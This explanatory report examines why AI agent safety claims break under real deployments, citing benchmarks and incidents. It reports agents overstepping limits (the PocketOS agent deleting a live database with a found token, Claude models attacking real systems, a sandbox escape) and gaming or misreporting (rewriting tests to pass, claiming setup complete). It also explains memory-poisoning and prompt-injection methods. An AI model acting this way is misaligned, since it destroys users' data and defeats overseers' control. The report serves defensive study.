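The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a shortcut that crosses the boundary. The shortcut is tempting because permitted tool calls return details that make an unauthorised next step seem natural, but never an instruction to take it. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The table shows five of the models, connected directly to the tools without an elaborate harness.

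| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted but also rarely completed a task. Ministral-3-14B, a mid-range model, had the highest share of runs that were both successful and within bounds.

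Drift was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without drifting on 86.18% of the tasks analysed. However, a person audited 20 of the tasks and found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them, so some of the drift may be due to faulty tasks.

Drift tended to recur on the same tasks. The three models with the highest drift rates drifted in about 83% to 86% of their runs on tasks where they drifted at least once. This makes repeating a run a poor safeguard, but it also lets testers find many of the problem tasks with a few runs each.

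Reading too much data was the most common type of drift for almost every model, and it mostly happened in the first half of a run. An integrator can prevent much of it by giving the agent access only to the records it needs. A more elaborate harness, in which the agent makes a plan and then executes it, reduced drift for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%, but mostly by making the agent less useful. Among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

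Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift occurs in ordinary deployments. They accepted a task automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, which excludes many tasks that agents handle well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest drift rate, was also one of the two models they used for these trials. The boundaries are based partly on unwritten professional norms, so an agent may have crossed a boundary that nobody had told it about.

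Results from the two benchmarks differ on whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that drift rises with task success, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no correlation. Three of the four models in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of tasks, which leaves little variation in task success to compare. Neither result gives a provider reason to expect a model to respect its limits just because it is more capable.

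### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

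The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

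PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent Saturday serving people whose bookings they could no longer see. Early accounts, such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describe significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

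Crane, the founder, writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Both agree that the token covered the whole account and that the deletion ran without any confirmation.

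The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them, and said it had broken every principle it was given. The deletion wasn't a git command (git tracks versions of code), so the quoted rule did not literally cover it. An agent's explanation after the event is also weak evidence of why it acted. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

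The PocketOS agent's task concerned only a staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a token for the live system, so it could delete customers' bookings. If a provider's safety claim had assumed that the agent works only in staging, PocketOS could honestly have said that it met this condition. A list of the agent's tools would not have shown this access, because the agent needed only the token and an ordinary command line. An integrator has to check every credential an agent can read, not just those it deliberately supplied, to find out what the agent can do.

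According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion requested by software, as they already did for deletions made through the website. This protects against the same mistake by any agent, however it obtains a token, but it does not stop an agent with an account-wide token from reading or changing data.

### A closed test network that was open

Anthropic made a mistake about network access similar to PocketOS's mistake about a credential. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection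 open.

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the agents had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal this. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. The assumption about network access was therefore false for about six months at a company with far more security expertise than most integrators.

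The prompt's false statement that the models could not reach real systems probably made things worse, because it often led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The prompt also did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. A wrong assumption about the network can mislead the agent as well as the people who rely on it.

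In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete their task. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that test.

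Anthropic also recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Still, a provider that is mistaken about an agent's network access cannot count on the model to detect the mistake and stop.

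The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended.

That is plausible for these four, in which the models used a connection that was already open. But in July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test in which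 the testers had connected it on purpose.

In October, Anthropic stopped relying on restrictions in its internal tests and cut live web access instead. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company did this because Claude had submitted real forms and worked around limits on which websites it could use. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that the measure will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

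Testing agents on machines disconnected from the internet is safer but could be less informative. Many customers' agents browse the live web, and a disconnected test gives little evidence about how they behave there. A simulated web can provide some of that evidence, although a model may act differently if it detects the simulation.

### Absent access and forbidden access

Access to a resource is absent if the agent cannot reach it by any means, because it has no working tool, credential or connection that leads there. Access is only forbidden if the agent could reach the resource but has instructions not to. The users of PocketOS's agent believed its access to the live database was absent, when it was at most forbidden. A software block makes access absent only if it covers every route, so removing a "delete database" tool achieves little if the agent can send the same command from a command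 line.

A provider can make it a condition of its safety claim that the agent has no route to the live database, because this is a fact about the deployment that the integrator can check without knowing anything about the model. A condition that the agent has a route but does not use it is circular, like a refund limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, because it assumes the behavior that the safety claim is supposed to establish. A provider that lists such a condition leaves the integrator to establish that behavior, which is part of the provider's own job.

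A safety claim can therefore rest on an agent's lack of access to a resource, once somebody has verified it, and the agent's rate of compliance then doesn't matter. If access is only forbidden, the claim can rest only on a measured rate of compliance, which would have to be very high. An agent that breaks a prohibition in 1 task in 1,000, a far better rate than the benchmarks found under pressure, has about a 63% chance of at least one breach over 1,000 independent tasks. Because the same tasks cause drift repeatedly, though, one company might see breaches every week and another none in a year.

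The 2026 incidents suggest testing directly whether an agent has access. In both, people relied on what they had intended or written down, and such a test could have shown them they were wrong.

| Condition | Weak evidence | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no open network connection | The prompt states that there is no internet access | Try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent can use |
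| The agent cannot reach the live database | Staff give it only staging tasks | Search everything it can read for credentials, and find out what each one allows |
| The agent cannot permanently delete data | The system prompt forbids it | Use the agent's credentials to delete a dummy volume, then restore it |

An integrator has to repeat these tests whenever someone changes the configuration, because one new file containing a token can make the condition false.

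The OpenAI escape shows that whether a tool or network access is really absent can also depend on the model. A sandbox that contains one model may have a flaw that a more skilled model can find. Deleting a credential is therefore safer than hiding it, and disconnecting a machine is safer than filtering its traffic. If a sandbox is the only barrier, a provider whose model is very good at breaking into computers needs evidence that the sandbox can contain that model.

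Many agents' tasks require access that could do harm. A maintenance agent, for example, can't remove old records without permission to delete them. The integrator can limit the risk by letting the agent work on a copy or making every deletion reversible, and in some cases it could require a formal proof before each action. The remaining risk depends on the model's behaviour, so the provider should measure that behaviour as Zhang and colleagues did, in tests where the agent is able to take the forbidden action and faces ordinary pressures.

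The refund agent involves both kinds of access. It cannot issue a refund above the payment tool's cap. It is forbidden to refund 40 euros to a customer who isn't entitled to it, but the tool would allow this, so for refunds of that kind the shop depends on the error rate the provider measured.

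## What persistent memory and multi-day runs do to a safety claim

The provider measured the refund agent's error rate in conversations that began with an empty memory and ended within 20 minutes. That rate is weak evidence about an agent that keeps notes and works through a weekend, even if the model, tools and permissions are the same. The longer-running agent acts on material left over from its earlier work, such as summaries, notes and half-finished tasks. The test conversations started with none of this material, so they covered only the beginning of a run, when the agent's instructions are complete and nothing has gone wrong yet.

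In contract notation, an assumption can be true when a run starts and false six hours later, without anyone having changed a setting.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to persistent memory, tools and messaging apps. The agent began deleting her mail without approval. Her screenshots show that she sent four messages from her phone within about three minutes, from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

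Yue explains, in posts that Willison reproduces, that the same instruction had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. A harness compacts a session when the text outgrows the model's context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. A model summarises the earlier text, and the summary replaces it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok on Her Inbox*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, presents this cause as Yue's belief, so it is likely but not established.

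Yue had tested her agent, but on an inbox too small to cause the failure. A provider that tests only short sessions can make the same mistake.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with a different model. The agent could list, read and delete emails and had the same instruction to wait. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

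Summaries lose restrictions because they are written to keep the work going, and they can describe the task well without mentioning what the agent must not do. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In one set of tests, summaries kept up to about 90% of instructions from 10,000-token sessions (a token is a word or part of a word), and fewer as sessions grew towards 100,000 tokens.

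In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks that each tempted the agent to break a rule. No model broke a rule while the full rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

Three of Chen's other results matter to anyone who writes or relies on a safety claim:

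- Rules in the system message, which the harness keeps intact, lost none of their effect. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user had given the rule in conversation, and by 45 when it came from memory.
- The rules that suffered most were company-specific ones, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for general norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Most stated limits are of the company-specific kind.
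- The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though with only 15 runs of each. An integrator that switches to a cheaper summarising model could therefore invalidate a provider's results without touching the agent's own model.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran five models through 1,800 simulated workplace tasks, with no attacker, to see what happens when an agent loses a rule. They counted only unauthorised actions that had a real effect in the simulation. When the rule was missing and the forbidden action was possible, agents took it in 55% of runs. They never did so when the action was impossible, so an agent without access to a live database cannot harm it by forgetting a rule against touching it. In a further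 comparison, the rate was 0% when summaries kept the limits and 87% when they omitted them. Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% measures how often agents act without authorisation after a summary omits the limits, not how often a harness produces such a summary.

### False and planted memories

Compaction happens within a session, whereas an entry in persistent memory can keep affecting the agent long after its source text is gone. The entry need not be malicious to cause harm. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents in 150 cases where a single memory record was either right or wrong, with everything else unchanged. One wrong record was enough to impair the agents' work and lead them to unsafe actions.

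An attacker can plant such a record. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker hides instructions in a document that the user asks an assistant to read. The assistant then stores a false fact, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. GPT-5.5 stored false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 false memories that concerned an agent's actions. When a later conversation retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Thinker to Society* that most defences work during training or within one interaction, so a threat that lies dormant in memory can get past them.

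*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted messages for longer, adding one message to one tool result and then letting the agent continue through a series of up to 60 ordinary tasks. None of the five memory systems compared was immune, though the effects varied a good deal. When a second model tailored the message to the memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. Some entries stayed in memory, while others spread because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, creating a new entry with the same content. Deleting the original entry would then leave the copies in place.

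*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents whose harnesses write and load memory more freely are easier to poison. One of the two agents it tested, Hermes, loads its stored memory into the system message at the start of each session. Since Chen found that the system message survives compaction, a planted entry in such an agent could outlast a rule the user typed into the conversation.

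### Gradual drift from the goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. In the authorization drift that Cao and colleagues measured, by contrast, the agent still pursues the user's goal but oversteps its limits to reach it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some goal drift in every agent tested over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, when the task required the agent to adapt and other people pressed it to change course.

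In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but newer models kept to that goal apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Many of them continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across versions of the experiment.

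A test that starts with a clean record would miss this weakness. An integrator could encounter it when replacing the model halfway through a long project, since the new model inherits the old one's record, including its mistakes. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and each experiment used ten runs or fewer, so the results show that drift can pass from one model to another but not how often current models would inherit it.

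### Errors that build on one another

An agent that relies on its own notes can come to treat a small mistake as an established fact. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim in memory survives when the agent rewrites its notes, because each new version carries over the contents of the last. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies an agent that looks up past records, answers a question and adds its answer to the same store. Even without an attacker, the agent's earlier mistakes can come to outnumber the correct records.

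Notes from correct work can also lead an agent to misbehave later. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents maintained software in which the code was correct and a test was out of date, so they updated the test. They kept a note over ten such sessions, and often wrote in it a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the code. Liang and colleagues then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without notes and 74% with them, while the notes barely affected Claude Fable 5. In a separate set of 50 cases, agents with notes rewrote correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown user role.

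All ten of the original sessions were legitimate. Someone who reviewed them one at a time would have found nothing to object to.

### Permission that outlives its task

Liang and colleagues also measured how an agent's authority can grow from one session to the next. An agent doing a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked for confirmation. The user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note. In a later session, an agent received that note and a task with much higher stakes, where it should have asked the user or run a check first. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified.

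Without notes, the two main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. All the notes came from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let H be the original exchange and m the note about it, and let sc() stand for the set of situations that each one covers. The note is too broad if it covers any situation that the exchange did not:

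> sc(m) ∖ sc(H) ≠ ∅

Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Agents given the exact transcript of the earlier session also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, because they worked out a general rule for themselves.

In these experiments, the agent decided whether to ask for approval. An integrator whose agent only has instructions to ask first may therefore meet the provider's approval condition in the first week and fail it in the second, with the same settings. If the payment software instead holds every large transfer until a person approves it, a "just proceed" note does not affect the hold.

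### Six agents over 14 days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents day and night for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access, and they could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers worked with them and tried to make them fail. The study reports at least ten significant security breaches.

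Some of the failures took time to develop. A researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. During that time they started a project of their own, a protocol for coordinating agents. In another case, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. A limit on the length of the agent's session would not have stopped those programs.

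Persistent memory can make an agent vulnerable to attack, but clearing it can also remove a safeguard. In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher later edited the document, and the agent followed the new rules by trying to shut down other agents and removing people from the server. Reading the agent's memory file would not have revealed the change, because the link stayed the same. In another case, an attacker took the owner's display name. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where it was already suspicious, but in a new private channel, without that history, it accepted the attacker as its owner and deleted its own files.

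Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they describe many attacks that the agents resisted. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run, so the agents did not work unsupervised for two weeks. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw partway through. A provider cannot assume that the harness it tested will stay the same over a run of this length.

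### From half an hour to three days

Suppose a provider tests a coding agent in half-hour sessions, and the agent has a 0.5% chance of a serious overstep in each hour. (These figures are invented.) If the hours are independent, the probability of at least one overstep in *t* hours is

> 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*t*

This gives an agent about a 0.25% chance of overstepping in 30 minutes and a 30% chance in 72 hours. The provider would expect one overstep in 400 half-hour tests. An integrator running ten agents for three days each would expect about three of them to overstep.

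But the hours are not independent, because each one starts with the context and memory from the one before. The table shows how much this can change the result.

| How the risk is spread | Over 30 minutes | Over 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every hour | 0.25% | 30% |
| 0.5% an hour for ten hours, then 2% an hour because compaction has dropped a rule | 0.25% | 73% |
| 5% an hour in one run out of ten, and none in the others | 0.25% | 10% |

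In the second row, the risk jumps once a rule is gone, as Chen and Wang and colleagues found. The third row is plausible because Cao and colleagues found that agents tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. Fewer runs go wrong there than in the first row, but each bad run contains several oversteps, and the average number per run is the same. The risk might also fall over time if the agent makes its most dangerous choices early, while it is still deciding what to read and which tools to use.

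Half-hour tests give the same result in all three cases, so a provider could not learn from any number of them whether the figure for three days is 10% or 73%. Running more agents doesn't remove the uncertainty if they share a memory, because one false entry can affect all of them. A person who checks the work every few hours could lower the risk if they stay attentive through the third day.

### How long current tests run

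The studies described here measure length in different units, and few of them come close to a working week.

| Study | Longest run or sequence |
|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | 5 minutes |
| Chen | One session that includes a compaction |
| Menon and colleagues | About 50 simulated steps |
| Wang and colleagues | About 100,000 tokens for most models, 220,000 for one |
| Liang and colleagues | Ten short sessions, then a new task |
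| Yang and colleagues | 60 tasks, in some cases after a long history of earlier conversations |
| Shapira and colleagues | 14 days, including one exchange of at least nine days |

Only the last of these followed agents for days, and it reports no failure rates. The others report them, but for much shorter or simulated work.

Hours alone are a poor measure of a run's length. The nine-day exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than the amount at which Wang and colleagues triggered compaction. An agent that reads a large inbox can pass that amount in a single session, as Yue's apparently did. The risk of losing instructions depends on how much the agent has read and written, whereas the risks from old notes and forgotten background programs depend on how much time has passed.

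The gap between tests and use is also likely to grow. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents could handle tasks four times as long in 14 months, and a test as long as today's longest tasks would be only a quarter of that length.

### Wording a condition on memory and run length

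"The agent should not run for extended periods" leaves almost everything open. A usable condition for the shop's maintenance agent might read as follows, with invented figures:

> A run ends after eight hours, 500 actions or 200,000 tokens, whichever comes first. The harness then stops every program and scheduled job the agent started. The shop's rules are in the system message, and the harness restores them word for word after each compaction. The agent may store facts about the database, but not permissions or instructions. Each note records its source and expires after 30 days. The claim applies to the named versions of the model, the harness and the summarising model.

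The three caps cover the different kinds of length, and the sentence about programs covers monitoring jobs like the one Shapira and colleagues' agent left running. Chen restored the rules word for word, which used about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although the method can still fail in harder tests. Wang and colleagues keep the user's restrictions in a separate list, which preserved over 90% of them.

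The terms about notes follow *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which recommends treating memory as its own safety boundary, with separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting entries. A recorded source and an expiry date address two of the failures listed in *MemSecBench* (2026): trusting an entry from an unreliable source and treating outdated information as current. The ban on storing permissions is the hardest term to enforce, because software can't reliably distinguish "the user dislikes long reports" from "the user dislikes being asked". Having a person read the notes is not enough either, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act on it.

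The shop can check most of these terms by experiment. It can give the agent a harmless rule, such as ending each report with a certain word, then fill the context until compaction occurs and see whether the agent still follows the rule. It can also plant a false note and look for its effects in the next session.

### The case for testing long runs

A provider that wants its safety claim to cover three-day runs has good reason to test some. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 100 contains a serious overstep, it needs 299 runs without one, by the same calculation as for the planted refunds. Those runs total about two and a half years of running time, but the provider can run all 299 agents at once and finish in three days. The bigger difficulties are getting enough computing power, building a realistic simulated workplace that stays consistent for three days, and finding oversteps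 in such long records.

A cheaper method is to start short tests from the middle of a long run. Menon and colleagues did this by giving models a record of a run that had already gone wrong, and a provider could do the same with compacted contexts and old notes from its own agents. These tests work well for dangers that somebody has already identified. They would probably not have revealed that two agents could keep each other busy for nine days, because nobody would have thought to prepare that starting point. A provider could therefore use short tests from many prepared states to estimate the rates of known failures, and fewer full-length runs to look for failures it hasn't imagined.

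A provider that does neither can still limit its claim to runs no longer than those it tested and have the harness enforce that limit. For the refund agent, the limit is 20 minutes. The claim would then match the evidence, but it would not cover a company that bought the agent to work through the weekend.

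## What happens when an agent is given more authority than the claim assumed

An integrator can lift a 20-minute limit on an agent's runs by changing one setting, and a safety claim that depended on the limit then no longer applies. Few providers publish limits precise enough for anyone to count such breaches, but there is better evidence about how much authority people give their agents.

### How much authority users grant

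Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in over 40%. It also measured the length of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

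Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any other command, so they effectively permit nearly everything. A safety claim that assumed a person approves every shell command would not have applied to a quarter of interactive sessions from the moment they began.

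These figures describe one product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the results and often undo mistakes. They predate August 2026, when an automated check became the default on several plans. Experienced users still pay attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

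Watching an agent prevents harm only if the person can interrupt it in time. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt sets off around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. Over the seven months of the study, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%, and mistakes in that work can affect live systems. The study excludes non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and where nobody may be there to interrupt.

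Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models look more restrained. Anthropic estimated that 80% of their tool calls come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible. But a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. A model produced these estimates, and it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

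Surveys suggest that companies grant wide authority too. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. In a different survey of 3,600 decision-makers, covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half said their AI can act on its own. Neither figure is broken down by what the agents can do, such as sending meeting reminders or moving money.

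### Sorting the evidence after a change

When an integrator exceeds a limit, some of the provider's evidence still applies, and safety engineers have long needed a way to tell which. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each test result a list of the designs and documents it was based on, with their version numbers. Software can then flag the result when any of those designs or documents changes.

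*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents. It labels each piece of evidence with the components the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the size of the change and the importance of the component determine whether the evidence is unaffected, needs human review, needs a retest or becomes invalid. For example, a major change of model invalidates evidence that depends critically on the model, but does not invalidate a test of an unrelated alarm. Srivastava illustrates the method with a hypothetical refund agent and has not tried it on a real agent.

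The same sorting works for the five conditions on the online shop's refund agent. In the table, "repeat" means the shop needs to run the same kind of test on the new configuration. "Void" means the old result no longer supports the claim and running the same test again wouldn't help.

| Evidence | Approval removed | Credential added | Network opened | Memory switched on | Run of a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
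| Check that the payment tool rejects sums above 200 euros | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tests in which people try to trick the agent | Holds | Void | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Trial of staff approvals | Void | Repeat | Holds | Holds | Repeat |
| Prompt-injection tests | Holds | Repeat | Void for web pages | Repeat | Repeat |
| Error rate from 30,000 conversations | Holds | Repeat | Repeat | Void | Void |

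The payment cap still holds after every change because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. The evidence about the agent's behaviour is much more likely to stop applying after a change.

Under Srivastava's rules, evidence awaiting a retest may support an existing permission until a deadline, but it can't justify a wider one. All five changes widen the agent's authority, so the shop should run the tests before making any of them.

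### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Suppose the shop removes the approval step in December because staff can't keep up. The claim about refunds above 50 euros no longer holds. The claim about the error rate still does, because the provider measured what the agent requested, not what staff approved, but any wrong refund can now cost the shop 200 euros. The tests with would-be fraudsters still show how often a given trick works, but not how many people will try it. More people may try once they learn that nobody checks, because a successful trick is now worth four times as much.

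Next, a developer gives the agent a credential for the live order database so that it can correct delivery addresses. The people who tried to trick the agent had only two tools to exploit, so their results don't cover attacks through the database. The credential also weakens the existing limit on refunds, even though the shop hasn't changed it. The payment tool rejects any refund above the price paid, which it looks up in the order record. An agent that can edit the record can raise the price first, so only the fixed cap of 200 euros still protects the shop. Staff who approve refunds may see the altered record too, so the approval trial needs repeating.

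An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this privilege creep and measures it by adding up the unneeded permissions an agent holds at each step. In 12 simulated workflows, this total averaged 13 for an agent that received permissions only when it needed them but never gave them back. Withdrawing each permission after its last use reduces the total to zero by design.

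Giving the agent network access lets it check parcels on delivery companies' websites. The prompt-injection results still apply to chat messages and order notes, but not to web pages. The error rate needs to be measured again because the agent now bases some decisions on pages it never saw in testing, including forged tracking pages. The argument that customer data can't leave the shop also fails, because it assumed the agent had no way to send data out.

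With memory switched on, the 30,000 test conversations represent only the agent's first conversation, when its memory is still empty. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then offers them to customers who signed for their delivery. If 2% of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations concern such deliveries (an invented figure), the agent could pay 20 wrong refunds a day, 200 times the rate in the provider's claim. Staff would never see the refunds below 50 euros, which might be most of them.

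Finally, the shop lets the agent work through its backlog in a single run that lasts a week. This breaks the limit on run length. It also breaks the limit on memory, because the harness deletes the agent's notes only when a conversation ends, and this one continues all week. An integrator could honestly report that persistent memory is off even though mistakes the agent made on Monday still affect its work on Friday. The agent also requests approvals at night and over the weekend, when the shop may have one tired supervisor or none. Cao and colleagues list other ways for an agent to exceed its time limit, such as scheduling follow-up work that nobody authorised.

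### Why two changes can matter more than their sum

The shop might test each of the five changes separately, find each one acceptable and then make all five. These tests would cover none of the 26 possible combinations of two or more changes.

Removing one safeguard can multiply the effect of another change. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent requests ten wrong refunds above 50 euros in 100 days, and staff stop nine of them. If memory makes such requests 50 times as common, the results are as follows:

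| Configuration | Wrong refunds requested in 100 days | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| As the provider assumed | 10 | 1 |
| Approval removed | 10 | 10 |
| Memory switched on | 500 | 50 |
| Both | 500 | 500 |

The two changes add 9 and 49 wrong payments when made separately, or 58 in total, but 499 when made together. The true difference could be larger, because a supervisor who saw five odd requests a day would probably ask why, and somebody would find the false note.

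Other combinations make a new kind of harm possible. If the agent has only the database credential, a dishonest customer might extract a few hundred addresses through the chat window before the 20 minutes are up. If it has only open network access, a malicious web page might obtain the current customer's details. If it has both, an attacker who has never contacted the shop could get the agent to upload the whole customer database.

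Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with a very small example. Let *u*₁ be the ability to read every customer's record, *u*₂ the ability to send data to any website, and *f* the forbidden outcome, a leak of the whole database. The rule is

> {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

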